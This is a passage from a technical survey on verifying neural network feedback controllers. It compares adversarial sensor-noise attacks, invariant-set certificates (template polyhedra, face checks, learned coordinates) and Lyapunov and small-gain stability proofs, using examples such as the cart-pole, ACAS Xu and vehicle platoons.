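As $T$ grows, this sum approaches the term $\mathrm{abs}(\Phi_{xw})\,\bar w$ in the certificate. For a linear policy and an exact plant model, the residual is zero and this is the certificate's only term, so the attack can get arbitrarily close to the certified bound. For a neural network, the attack is only a good guess, because its design ignores the residual.

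Wang and colleagues ran the attack for 2,500 steps, or 50 seconds, and compared it with random errors of the same maximum size over a million steps, which is about five and a half hours of simulated time. At attack level 5 they found the following deviations of the pole:

| At attack level 5 (0.07°) | Units | Degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation under random errors | 1.1 | 0.015 |
| Largest deviation in a million random steps | 5.2 | 0.073 |
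| Largest deviation under the attack | 31.4 | 0.44 |
| Certified limit | at most 50 | at most 0.70 |

The last row follows from the certificate at level 5.3, which also covers every smaller error.

Below level 1 the certified limit and the attack's result coincide, so the certificate is essentially exact there, probably because the residual is negligible while the pole barely moves. At higher levels the certified limit is too high, because it is computed as if the residual pushed in the worst direction at every step, and the attack's result is too low, because the attack doesn't exploit the residual. At level 5 the true worst case lies between 31.4 and 50 units, a factor of at most 1.6. Wang and colleagues left closing this gap to future work.

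### Why random simulation missed it

The largest deviation in the random run was 4.7 standard deviations, roughly the maximum expected from a million draws from a normal distribution. The attack reached about 29 standard deviations. If the deviation followed a normal distribution, the probability of one this large at any one step would be below $10^{-160}$, so a longer simulation would not have found it.

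Wang and colleagues explain that the attack excites the loop's resonance. The effects of well-timed perturbations add up until they die out, whereas those of random perturbations mostly cancel. In the earlier example, the plant rotates the state by 45° per step and scales it by 0.9. The worst perturbation is a square wave that changes sign every four steps, in time with the rotation. It drives the first state to its bound of 5.70, which is 6.5 times the standard deviation under uniformly distributed random perturbations. If the factor is 0.99 instead, oscillations die out more slowly, and the worst case rises to about 60 while the standard deviation rises only to 2.9, a ratio of about 21.

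The random run is a fair estimate if the sensor's errors are independent from one step to the next, but real errors often aren't. In the example with the factor 0.99, a smooth vibration of the same maximum size at the loop's own frequency would still drive the state to about 50, and such a vibration can occur without an attacker.

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes a test in which timing also mattered. The test used a neural network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. With disturbances of up to 0.04, always pushing the network's output the same way drove the aircraft off the taxiway. With a maximum of 0.035 this no longer worked, but a search over sequences found one that did, by turning the aircraft right and then sharply left. Testing only the constant disturbance would have made the controller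 appear safe at 0.035.

The cart-pole attack needs a model of the plant, but an attacker can learn one. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, Weng and colleagues (2020) attacked policies controlling a cart-pole and a simulated fish, walker and humanoid. Attacks that used a learned model of the dynamics drove these systems into unsafe states far more effectively than attacks without a model.

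### The quantized policy

Wang and colleagues then rounded the network's output to discrete levels and ran Algorithm 1 again. The Lipschitz baseline doesn't apply to this policy at any attack level, because the rounded output has no Lipschitz constant. Algorithm 1 still certified a region of attack levels and deviation limits. Wang and colleagues present the region as a curve but don't quantify the loss from rounding.

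A rounded policy cannot make arbitrarily small corrections, so the pole keeps moving by some minimum amount that depends on the spacing of the levels. When there are disturbances, no method can certify a limit smaller than this. With a continuous policy that stabilizes the pole, the deviation shrinks to zero as the sensor error does.

This experiment is direct evidence that the method works on a discontinuous policy, although it covers only one small network on a plant with four states.

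### The least noise that makes a discrete-action controller fail

A later method works only for policies that choose from a finite list of actions. Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, compute the smallest sensor error that can drive such a controller from a given initial state into an unsafe one.

At each step, the error affects the plant only through the action that the policy chooses. A cart-pole controller with two actions therefore has only two possible next states from any given state, whatever the error. A continuous policy could produce infinitely many. The possible futures form a tree with one branch per action, and the search proceeds as follows:

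1. For the current state, find the action that the policy chooses without any error. This branch costs nothing.
2. For every other action, find the smallest error that would make the policy choose it. A binary search does this by asking a static verifier again and again whether some error of a given size can produce the action.
3. Among all unexplored branches in the tree, follow the one with the smallest error.
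4. Stop when a branch reaches an unsafe state.

The error needed for a whole path is the largest error needed on any of its branches. The search tries branches that need smaller errors first, so the first unsafe path it finds needs the smallest possible error (to within the binary search's tolerance of 0.01% of each sensor's range). If the search stops early, it has still ruled out failure within a fixed number of steps for all errors smaller than the one it had reached.

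Krish and colleagues used the verifier nnenum, but any verifier that can handle the question in step 2 would work. The test problems in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) included questions of this kind for networks with 129 to 512 neurons.

The method was applied to four systems. The errors in this table are percentages of each measurement's full range and can affect several measurements at once.

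| System | Actions | Failure | Smallest error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 5 | Aircraft closer than 500 ft | 0.6% |
| Rejoining an aircraft formation | 16 | Closer than 150 ft to the lead aircraft | 7.2% |
| Cart-pole | 2 | Tilt above 12°, or cart off the track | 1.6% |
| Lunar lander | 4 | Landing outside the pad, or drifting too far sideways | 0.1% |

For ACAS Xu, 0.6% means about 385 ft in distance and 2.3° in each angle. An error in the distance alone would have to exceed 10% of the range to cause a collision, but an error of 5° in the most sensitive angle is enough by itself. For the cart-pole, 1.6% of the angle range is 0.0134 radians, or 0.77°. (The paper prints 0.1338 radians, apparently a misprint.)

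The exact minimum can also be used to judge other attacks. Krish and colleagues ran three published attacks on 50 cart-pole trials in which a 1.6% perturbation was enough to succeed. One attack, which perturbs the measurements whenever the network's output strongly favors one action, first succeeded at 14.7%. Another, which uses a prediction model to choose the most critical moments, first succeeded at 13.2%. A tester relying on either would have overestimated the controller's tolerance by a factor of eight or nine. The third, which trains a second network as the adversary, first succeeded at 1.65% but needed 2.5% to succeed in every trial.

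Each minimum holds for one initial state. The lander's 0.1%, for example, comes from a start at a horizontal position of 0.45, close to the edge of the pad at 0.5. To cover a range of states, Krish and colleagues repeat the search from many sampled states, which gives no guarantee for the states in between. For ACAS Xu they also tried Bayesian optimization, which fits a smooth model to earlier results and uses it to pick the next state. It got close to the minimum in about 110 searches, while random sampling needed more than 200. But it often settled on 0.65% and missed the true minimum of 0.63% on the grid of sampled states, which lay where the required error jumps from one state to the next.

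The 0.6% figure for ACAS Xu also depends on the two aircraft speeds, which Krish and colleagues held fixed. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) finds that the system is unsafe even when the sensors are perfect, the intruder flies straight and the aircraft follows every advisory immediately. So 0.6% is not a safe margin for the whole system.

Krish and colleagues also limited the cart-pole search to 15 steps, about 0.3 seconds, because the tree can double in size with each step. Two actions give up to 32,768 paths over 15 steps, and the 16 actions of the formation problem would give about $10^{18}$. For ACAS Xu, they avoided a fixed limit by searching backwards from collisions until they reached a safe state.

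Wang and colleagues certify that a continuous policy keeps the tilt within 0.7° indefinitely, despite errors in one measurement. Krish and colleagues make a two-action policy fail within 15 steps, with errors in all four measurements and a tilt limit of 12°. The cart-pole figures of 0.07° and 0.77° are therefore not lower and upper bounds on the same limit.

Results for a discrete policy may not carry over even to a continuous policy for the same task. Krish and colleagues made the formation controller discrete by allowing four settings each for rudder and throttle. When they replayed the harmful measurement errors on the original controller with continuous output, the aircraft came close to the collision distance but never crossed it.

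## Finding invariant sets of other shapes

The cart-pole certificate applies to a linear model of the plant. If the plant's equations are strongly nonlinear, one can instead propose a set of states directly and check whether the loop ever leaves it. A box is the easiest set to propose, because static verifiers take boxes as input. But the rotation example showed that a loop can have invariant sets without having an invariant box.

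*Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* illustrates this with a mass pushed by a force $u$. Its position $x_1$ and velocity $x_2$ obey

$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = u,$$

where the dot denotes the rate of change. Consider the box in which both variables lie between $-1$ and $1$. At the corner $(1, 1)$ the mass is at its right-hand limit and still moving right. A force needs time to change the velocity, so the mass overshoots the limit whatever the controller does. Every box around the origin has such a corner, so no controller of any kind can make one invariant. The same problem arises in most mechanical systems, because the controller applies a force and can't change the velocity at once.

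Cutting off the dangerous corners helps. With the controller $u = -2x_1 - 3x_2$, the hexagon

$$|x_1| \le 1, \qquad |x_2| \le 1, \qquad |x_1 + x_2| \le 1$$

is invariant. Its right side, $x_1 = 1$, contains only states with $x_2 \le 0$, where the mass is at rest or moving back. On the top side, $x_2 = 1$, the position is between $-1$ and $0$, so the velocity changes at a rate of $-2x_1 - 3 \le -1$. On the slanted side, $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, the sum changes at a rate of $-2$. The opposite sides follow by symmetry.

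### Growing a set from the starting states

Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, let the loop itself determine the size of the set. Their method is for discrete-action policies, so it covers jumps from the outset. The user supplies the trained ReLU network, the plant's equations, bounds on the disturbances to the state and the measurement, a set $X_0$ of starting states, and the unsafe states. The user also chooses a template, which is a list of directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$. A template polyhedron is a set of the form

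$$\{x : d_i \cdot x \le b_i \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, m\}.$$

The template fixes the directions of the faces, and the algorithm computes their positions $b_i$ as follows:

1. Enclose all states that the loop can reach in one step from $X_t$ in a union $X_{t+1}$ of template polyhedra.
2. Stop without a verdict if $X_{t+1}$ contains an unsafe state.
3. Stop with success if $X_{t+1}$ lies inside $X_0 \cup \dots \cup X_t$. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

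If the algorithm succeeds, the union $X_0 \cup \dots \cup X_t$ passes the one-step test, because each $X_i$ in it leads into $X_{i+1}$, and $X_{t+1}$ lies inside the union. The algorithm may also run forever.

For example, suppose a sign policy controls the plant $x[t+1] = 1.2\,x[t] + u[t] + w[t]$, with $|w| \le 0.3$, by choosing between the actions $-0.5$ and $0.5$. The algorithm starts from $X_0 = \{0\}$, where the two actions tie, so $X_1$ consists of the intervals $[-0.8, -0.2]$ and $[0.2, 0.8]$. The next sets are $X_2 = [-0.76, 0.76]$ and $X_3 = [-0.8, 0.8]$. Since $X_3$ lies inside $X_1 \cup X_2$, the algorithm stops and returns $[-0.8, 0.8]$, the same interval that Algorithm 1 found with $K_0 = -1.2$.

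In higher dimensions, step 1 uses mixed-integer programming. For each direction $d$, each action $a$ and each polyhedron $P$ in $X_t$, a solver computes

$$\max\; d \cdot x' \quad \text{subject to} \quad x' = f(x, a) + c, \quad y = g(x) + e, \quad s_j(y) \le s_a(y) \text{ for all } j,$$

where $x$ ranges over $P$, and $c$ and $e$ over the allowed disturbances. The function $g$ gives the measurement, and $s_j$ is the network's score for action $j$. The 0-or-1 variables of the exact encoding describe the ReLUs. If the plant itself switches between equations, as a ball does when it hits the ground, each equation gets its own problem. For nonlinear equations, the algorithm divides the relevant variables into cells, bounds the next state from each cell by interval arithmetic, and adds a 0-or-1 variable for each cell.

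Jumps in the policy don't cause problems here, because the solver handles each action separately and, when actions tie, includes the state under every tied action. The solver also analyzes the state and action together, so it never combines a state with an action that the policy would not choose there. Bacci and colleagues compared this with a simpler method, which first computes the range of measurements for each action from the network alone and then passes these ranges to the plant. The simpler method failed on every controller they tested.

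The choice of template matters just as much. In one test problem, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 m/s, and the follower always either accelerates or brakes at 1 m/s². Boxes bound the two cars' positions separately and don't track the distance between them, so the computed set soon includes states where the cars have crashed. Octagons also bound sums and differences of pairs of variables, including the distance. But they still bound the positions, which grow for as long as the cars drive, so the computed set never becomes invariant. The template that worked bounds the distance, the speeds and the follower's acceleration, and leaves the positions unbounded. The resulting set is infinitely long, which the one-step test allows.

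Bacci and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of up to 64 neurons and gave each verification 300 seconds.

| System | Template | Controllers certified | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | box | 11 of 11 | 40 s |
| Car following, exact measurements | custom | 20 of 22 | 171 s |
| Car following, measurement errors up to 0.05 | custom | 5 of 22 | 124 s |
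| Cart-pole, steps of 0.001 s | custom | 4 of 6 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.02 s | custom | 3 of 6 | 174 s |

The fall from 20 certified controllers to 5 doesn't establish that few controllers stay safe under measurement errors, as the researchers infer, because the algorithm also fails when its sets are too loose or it runs out of time. The cart-pole proofs use the nonlinear equations and show that the tilt stays within 12° forever, but only if measurements are exact. The template bounds only the pole's angle and angular speed, so the cart may roll any distance. Someone also has to design each template by hand, although one template worked for several controllers of the same plant.

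### Moving the faces of a box

Harapanahalli and colleagues work in continuous time, where a state cannot leave a box without crossing one of its faces. It is therefore enough to check the faces. (In discrete time it is not, as the sign policy showed on $[-0.4, 0.4]$.)

For each state variable $x_i$, the method computes an upper bound on $\dot x_i$ over the face of the box where $x_i$ is largest, and a lower bound over the face where it is smallest. If no upper bound is positive and no lower bound is negative, no trajectory can leave through a face, so the box is invariant. This follows from Nagumo's theorem, a classical result on invariant sets. A system with $n$ states needs only $2n$ bounds.

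The method then moves each face of the box at a velocity equal to its bound. If all faces start by moving inwards or standing still, they continue to do so, and every box this produces is invariant. For $\dot x = -x + w$ with $|w| \le 0.3$, the upper face of $[-c, c]$ moves at velocity $-c + 0.3$, so a box that starts at $c = 1$ shrinks towards $[-0.3, 0.3]$. Every trajectory that starts in the first box converges to the final one. Running this motion backwards in time gives larger invariant boxes until the check fails.

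A linear change of coordinates extends this to slanted sets. For the pushed mass with $u = -2x_1 - 3x_2$, let $z_1 = 2x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 + x_2$. Then $\dot z_1 = -z_1$ and $\dot z_2 = -2z_2$, so every box around the origin in the new coordinates is invariant. In the original coordinates these boxes are parallelograms, or parallelotopes if there are more than two states. For a nonlinear loop, Harapanahalli and colleagues find suitable coordinates from a linear approximation, using the slope of CROWN's bounding lines for the policy instead of the network's derivative.

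They tested this on two vehicles with eight states in total. A ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons steers the leader, and a conventional controller makes the other vehicle follow. Verifying one parallelotope took 0.38 seconds, and computing a nested family of 93 took about 40 seconds. The first of these sets is small. Within it, the leader stays within 0.06 of its resting position in each direction, while the obstacles the network learned to avoid are several units away. The method also needs a first candidate that passes, and Song and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify how to look for another if that one fails.

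*Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* avoids this difficulty by training the controller to fit the set, and it allows sets with more faces than a parallelotope. The hexagon has three pairs of sides but the system has only two states, so the method adds a third coordinate, $y_3 = x_1 + x_2$, to $y_1 = x_1$ and $y_2 = x_2$. The hexagon is then the slice of a cube where $y_3 = y_1 + y_2$, and the method only has to check each face where it meets this slice. For example, on the face $y_1 = 1$, $y_3 \le 1$ implies $y_2 \le 0$, as in the calculation by hand.

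During training, the loss function includes a penalty for every face that moves outwards:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\overline v_i + \varepsilon) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-\underline v_i + \varepsilon),$$

where $\overline v_i$ and $\underline v_i$ are the computed speeds of the upper and lower faces and $\varepsilon$ is a small margin. Training continues until all faces move inwards. The output is a controller together with a certified polytope, so the method does not suit an authority that has to judge a finished controller.

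Its largest test was a platoon of 28 vehicles with 56 states, under disturbances of up to 10% of each vehicle's acceleration. Preparation took 478 seconds and training took 1,040 seconds, compared with 36 and 6.9 seconds for a platoon of four vehicles with eight states. The number of faces grows linearly with the number of vehicles, and all vehicles share one small network with six inputs. The experiment therefore shows that the face check scales to many states, but not that it can handle a single network with 56 inputs.

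A faster method can certify a smaller set. On a three-state Segway model with errors of up to 2% in each of 11 parameters, the method took 150 seconds in total. FI-ODE, an earlier method that checks many points on the boundary of a set, took 2,758 seconds but certified about 100 times the volume. The paper suggests that FI-ODE certified more because it can shape its set during training, whereas the polytope's shape is fixed in advance.

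The face check uses CROWN's lines rather than the network's derivative, so it also works for policies with jumps. But the continuous-time proof also requires each starting state to have only one trajectory, and a jump can violate this. Suppose $\dot x = 0$ for $x \le 0$ and $\dot x = 1$ for $x > 0$. The set $x \le 0$ passes the face check because the speed at its boundary is zero. Yet $x(t) = t$ starts at zero, obeys the equation at every later time, and leaves the set. Both papers rule this out by assuming that the loop has no jumps, so their proofs do not cover discontinuous policies. A digital controller that holds each action until the next sample needs the discrete-time test instead.

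For linear plants with ReLU policies, the face check can be exact. Jouret, Saoud and Olaru (2023), in *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers*, divide the state space into the regions on which the network is linear. On the part of a face that lies in one region, the outward speed is linear, so it is largest at a corner of that part. Checking a finite number of corners is then enough to determine whether a given polytope is invariant, even if it has obstacles cut out of it. The algorithm only has to compute the regions that touch the boundary, and it gets the exact linear formula for each one from the network's derivative at a single point inside it. Jouret and colleagues list the discontinuous step function among the neuron types they allow, but their proof treats the loop as continuous.

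### Learning curved coordinates

A parallelogram is a box seen through a linear change of coordinates. Song and colleagues replace the linear map with an invertible neural network $T$, so the set can be curved. $T$ assigns to every state $x$ a point $z = T(x)$, and its inverse recovers $x$ from $z$. If $f$ is the original loop, then the loop in the new coordinates is

$$g(z) = T\bigl(f(T^{-1}(z))\bigr).$$

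The inputs are a finished controller, a discrete-time model of the plant, and the centre and size that an expert would like the set to have. The method has three steps:

1. Fix the cube $C$ of all $z$ whose coordinates lie between $-1$ and $1$.
2. Train $T$ so that $g$ appears to keep the cube inside itself. The controller stays as it is.
3. Use the static verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that $g(C) \subseteq C$.

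If step 3 succeeds, the set $T^{-1}(C)$ is invariant for the original loop. For any $x$ in this set, $T(x)$ lies in $C$, so $T(f(x)) = g(T(x))$ also lies in $C$, and therefore $f(x)$ lies in $T^{-1}(C)$. Here the verifier bounds the map, the plant and the policy as a single function, which preserves the action's dependence on the state.

In step 2, Song and colleagues train by simulating three time steps from sample points in the cube and penalizing any point that leaves a slightly smaller cube. For the pendulum and the cart-pole, each round uses up to about 12,000 points. These include random points inside the cube, points on its boundary, points found by a gradient search for the worst deviations, and stored points that caused problems in earlier rounds. Another penalty pulls the set's centre towards the expert's choice. Training can stop early if several consecutive rounds find no point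 that escapes and a new gradient search then finds none either.

The method certified an invariant set for each of the 45 controllers tested, which were trained by reinforcement learning and had 24 or 128 neurons.

| Plant | States | Controllers certified | Preferred volume | Median certified volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 20 of 20 | 1.800 | 1.307 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 20 of 20 | 0.896 | 0.346 |
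| Planar aircraft | 6 | 5 of 5 | 51.2 | 0.012 |

A baseline adapted from a 2024 method by Yang and colleagues certified none of the 45. The original method trains the controller and its certificate together, but Song and colleagues kept the controller fixed. The result shows that a joint-training method does not automatically work on a finished controller. It is weak evidence about which method is better, because the baseline could not adjust the controller as it was designed to. The baseline also searches for a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that falls along every trajectory. A controller that only keeps the state bounded may have no such function even if it has an invariant set.

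The small volume of the certified sets is a weakness in six dimensions. For the aircraft, their median volume is about 0.02% of the preferred volume, so a typical set would cover at most about one in 4,000 starting states drawn at random from the preferred box. The sets' ranges for position and for one of the speeds are still about as wide as the experts wanted. Multiplying the median ranges of all six variables gives a box of volume 4.2, and a typical set fills about 0.3% of it, whereas an ellipsoid in six dimensions would fill 8% of its box. The aircraft can therefore start with a large deviation in one variable only if the other variables have closely matching values.

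Nobody knows the largest invariant set of these loops, so the small volume could be due to the controllers or to the method. The model also has no perturbation term, so any real disturbance or sensor error could push the state out of the certified set. These certificates are weaker in this respect than those for the linear plant.

### Searching with gradients, proving without them

To adjust $T$, step 2 relies heavily on gradients, which the training algorithm computes by differentiating through the whole loop, including the policy. These gradients can be misleading if the policy is discontinuous. For the sign policy with no disturbance, $f(x) = 1.2\,x - 0.5\,\mathrm{sign}(x)$, and the derivative is 1.2 wherever it exists. The plant has the same derivative without a controller, so the gradient doesn't reflect the policy's stabilizing effect.

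Step 3 doesn't need a derivative of the policy. It only checks whether the image of the cube lies in the cube, which is the one-step test in other coordinates. A poor gradient can therefore waste training time or produce a candidate that fails the check, but it can't cause a false certificate to be accepted. Song and colleagues do not discuss discontinuous policies, but their proof applies to such policies without change.

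The same separation allows the search to use a different policy from the one the verifier checks. For a rounded policy, one could train $T$ on the network before rounding and then verify the loop with rounding included. This works if rounding shifts the next state by less than the margin left after training. The verifier still has to bound a jump in the middle of a long calculation. The half-step rule or splitting at the thresholds would help, but neither is guaranteed to give tight enough bounds.

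The method of Bacci and colleagues grows sets that are proven enclosures from the start, so it has no separate search and needs no gradients. It does depend on a good template. In polytope training, gradients change the controller, and the final check covers only the speeds of the faces. That check still excludes jumps, because of the continuous-time proof rather than the training gradients.

### Sets for any controller, and simpler controllers

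The maximal controlled invariant set contains every state from which some controller could keep the system within its limits. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) approximates this set for plants whose model contains a neural network. The network predicts the plant's motion rather than choosing the actions.

Their algorithm starts with the set of all permitted states and shrinks it. It covers the state space with boxes and, for each box, looks for a single action that moves the whole box into the remaining set. If it finds none, it splits the box, and it discards pieces that still fail at the finest resolution. It repeats this until nothing changes. For the plant $x[t+1] = 1.2\,x[t] + u[t]$ with $|u| \le 0.5$ and permitted states $|x| \le 3$, every action from a state above 2.92 leads to a state above 3. Removing these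 states lowers the limit to 2.92, which rules out states above 2.85, and the limit keeps falling toward 2.5.

The algorithm needs to test only finitely many of the infinitely many possible actions. It encloses the next states in a box whose edges depend linearly on the action. As the action varies, the box can start or stop fitting inside the remaining set only when one of its edges crosses an edge of the set. These crossings divide the actions into regions, so testing one action per region is enough.

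The result assigns one fixed action to each box, so the certified controller is a lookup table whose output generally jumps between boxes. A second calculation finds states from which no controller can succeed. No policy's invariant set within the same limits can contain these states, so they give an upper bound on certified volume, which the aircraft results lack. So far, Ye and colleagues have tested only plants with two state variables and no disturbances. With 1,024 divisions per variable, the computation took less than 4 seconds for a lane-keeping model and 80 seconds for a model of motion through a turbulent flow. With 4,096 divisions, the flow model took 34 minutes.

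A controlled invariant set can also serve as a test for a finished network. If the network's action at every state in the set leads back into the set, the loop is safe. For a linear plant and a polyhedral set, this is a linear condition on the network's inputs and outputs, which a static verifier can check without simulating the loop. A study of automated lane keeping used such constraints and found counterexamples for three neural controllers within minutes, even where the network normally performed as well as the optimization-based controller used for comparison. Accounting for the controller's ability to sense the road ahead reduced false alarms. A counterexample generally shows that the network leaves the chosen set, but the network might still keep the car in its lane within a different set. Only leaving the maximal set means that no later action can guarantee safety.

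If the network is too hard to verify, one can replace it with a simpler controller. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) train a decision tree to imitate the network, with more weight on states where a wrong action would have worse consequences. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the measurement and then returns a fixed action, so its output jumps wherever a test result changes. Because the action is constant within each branch, the closed loop is piecewise linear if the plant is, and a logic solver can analyze it exactly.

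They used this to prove that a tree never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle must keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The solver proved that the ball always returns to the upper half of the screen within 40 steps. The set of states with the ball in the upper half is not invariant by itself, because the ball comes down, but it forms an invariant set together with all the states visited on the way back. In the first attempt, the solver found a case in which the tree lost, and lengthening the paddle slightly fixed this.

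The proof covers the tree, not the network that the tree imitates. For the cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues checked safety only for the first ten time steps of a linear model, so they didn't establish an invariant set.

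## What gradient-based certificates offer and where they fail

An invariant set limits where the state can go, but the state may settle, oscillate or wander inside it. Proofs that use the policy's slope, gain or Lipschitz constant can often also show that the state converges to its equilibrium, how fast it converges, and that small perturbations cause only small deviations.

### The small-gain condition

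If every signal comes back smaller after one trip round a feedback loop, it dies out. Lemma 1 of Wang and colleagues turns this into a test. Suppose the policy satisfies $|\pi(y)| \le \gamma\,|y|$ whenever $|y| \le y_\infty$, where $|\cdot|$ now means the largest component. The number $\gamma$ is the policy's gain on that region. Let $g_u$ and $g_w$ be the plant's peak-to-peak gains from action and perturbation to measurement. Without modelling error, the lemma requires

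$$\gamma\,g_u < 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{g_w\,\bar w}{1 - \gamma\,g_u} \le y_\infty.$$

Solving $|y| \le g_w\,\bar w + g_u\,\gamma\,|y|$ for $|y|$ gives the fraction, which then bounds the measurement at all times. Modelling error adds a second loop, whose gain must also be below 1.

For the plant $x[t+1] = 0.5\,x[t] + u[t] + w[t]$ with $y = x$, both plant gains are 2. With a policy gain of 0.25 and perturbations up to 0.3, the bound is $0.6/(1 - 0.5) = 1.2$. The bound is proportional to the perturbation size, so one calculation covers every size up to a limit.

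Wang and colleagues state the lemma for Lipschitz policies, but their proof uses only the gain, so the lemma also covers policies that jump anywhere except at $y = 0$. For example, rounding $y$ to the nearest multiple of $s$ has gain 2, because the output jumps from 0 to $s$ at $y = s/2$.

This doesn't make the baseline work for the rounded cart-pole policy. If a policy with discrete output levels has a finite gain, its output must be exactly zero near $y = 0$. An almost upright pole then falls freely, whereas a loop gain below 1 would keep every small enough deviation small. The lemma's conditions therefore cannot hold for such a policy on an unstable plant, whichever linear part one moves into the plant.

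### The Jacobian at the equilibrium

Lemma 2 of Wang and colleagues requires the policy's derivative only at the origin. The lemma assumes that there is no modelling error or perturbation, that $\pi(0) = 0$, and that the policy has Jacobian $K_0$ at zero. The origin is then asymptotically stable if every eigenvalue of $A + BK_0C$ has absolute value below 1, and unstable if some eigenvalue has absolute value above 1.

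The test takes one eigenvalue calculation, but it doesn't give a region in which the conclusion holds. With the plant $x[t+1] = 1.2\,x[t] + u[t]$, the continuous version of the sign policy has slope $-1$ at zero, so the eigenvalue is 0.2 and nearby states converge quickly. Beyond $|x| = 2.5$ the state diverges, because the policy's input has magnitude at most 0.5, which is too small to stop the growth. This limit can't be determined from the Jacobian at zero.

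*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses a solver based on interval arithmetic to check that a Lyapunov function decreases along every trajectory. Close to the equilibrium, both the function and its rate of change approach zero, so every interval enclosure contains zero and the solver can't confirm the decrease. For a small ball around the equilibrium, the paper instead linearizes the closed loop, using its Jacobian.

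### Slope bounds and matrix inequalities

A bound on the ratio of action to state shows how strongly the policy pushes back. For the continuous version of the sign policy on $[-1, 1]$, the ratio $u/x$ lies between $-1$ and $-0.5$. The plant's next state is therefore between 0.2 and 0.7 times the current one, and with a perturbation

$$|x[t+1]| \le 0.7\,|x[t]| + \bar w.$$

For $\bar w \le 0.3$, this inequality implies that $[-1, 1]$ is invariant, that without perturbation the deviation shrinks by at least 30% per step, and that with perturbation the state eventually stays arbitrarily close to the range $|x| \le \bar w/0.3$. The argument fails for the sign policy because the ratio is $-0.5/|x|$, which decreases without bound as $x$ approaches zero.

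Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, apply such bounds to every neuron. A ReLU with input $z_i$ and output $\eta_i$ satisfies $\eta_i(z_i - \eta_i) \ge 0$. Suppose a solver finds a positive definite matrix $P$, weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$ and a rate $\rho < 1$ such that

$$x_+^\top P\,x_+ \;-\; \rho^2\,x^\top P\,x \;+\; 2\sum_i \lambda_i\,\eta_i\,(z_i - \eta_i) \;\le\; 0$$

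for all values of $x$ and $\eta$, where $x_+$ is the next state. The sum is never negative for real neurons, so $x^\top P\,x$ shrinks by at least the factor $\rho^2$ at every step. This proves exponential convergence from every starting state.

The condition is a matrix inequality because every term in it is quadratic. For a trained controller and a fixed rate, finding $P$ and the weights is a convex problem. A similar inequality bounds the total cost of a trajectory, which an invariant set does not do.

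The form above applies only to networks without biases whose equilibrium is at zero. For other networks, Calafiore and El Ghaoui require the same inequality to hold for the difference between any two inputs to each neuron, which limits the neuron's slope everywhere and so rules out every jump. A global certificate is impossible for an unstable plant whose actuator has limited force, as the divergence beyond 2.5 shows, so such loops must be checked on a region instead.

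The quadratic bounds are loose because many functions other than the ReLU satisfy them. In *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025) describe each ReLU, with input $z$ and output $\eta$, exactly by $\eta \ge 0$, $\eta \ge z$ and $\eta\,(\eta - z) = 0$. They search for a Lyapunov function that is a polynomial in the state and the neurons' outputs, and prove the necessary inequalities by writing polynomials as sums of squares.

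These Lyapunov methods assume less than slope-based methods do. The closed loop only has to be locally bounded, and only the parts of the network that the Lyapunov function uses have to be continuous, so the methods can cover some policies with jumps. However, deciding asymptotic stability is NP-hard in general, even if the network has a single neuron.

### Grids whose gaps a Lipschitz constant covers

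A Lipschitz constant also lets a tool evaluate the loop at finitely many points and draw conclusions about the states in between. If a function takes the values $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ at two points a distance $h$ apart, then between them it is at least

$$\frac{\phi_1 + \phi_2}{2} - \frac{L\,h}{2},$$

where $L$ is its Lipschitz constant. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, use this in their tool DeepNNC. At each chosen time it searches for the smallest and largest value of each state variable, adding points where the lower bound is weakest. It needs only the loop's output, so the network can have any architecture.

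On the paper's test problems, DeepNNC was on average 37 times faster than the tool Sherlock, 56 times faster than Verisig 2.0 and 768 times faster than ReachNN*. However, it covers only a finite time span, and it handles several starting variables by nesting one search inside another, which multiplies the number of search points.

DeepNNC estimates the Lipschitz constant by taking the largest ratio of output change to input change between evaluated points and multiplying it by a factor above 1. The soundness proof holds only if this estimate is at least the true constant, which a finite sample cannot guarantee.

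A function has no finite Lipschitz constant across a jump, so sampling cannot estimate one. For example, the sign policy without perturbation gives the closed loop $f(x) = 1.2\,x - 0.5\,\mathrm{sign}(x)$. On a grid over $[-0.4, 0.4]$ with spacing $h = 0.1$, every grid point moves to a state of size at most 0.38, but 0.05 moves to $-0.44$, outside the interval. The largest sampled ratio $L$ is 3.8. Reducing the spacing to 0.01 raises $L$ to 48.8, so the allowance $L\,h/2$ grows from 0.19 to 0.244 instead of shrinking with the spacing.

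Methods for random disturbances often make similar assumptions. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy together with a function $V \ge 0$ that is at most 1 on the starting states and at least $\lambda$ on the unsafe ones. The expected value of $V$ falls by a fixed amount per step until the system reaches its target. The probability of reaching an unsafe state before the target is then at most $1/\lambda$, and the paper proves a tighter bound. This method suits disturbances that have no useful worst-case bound.

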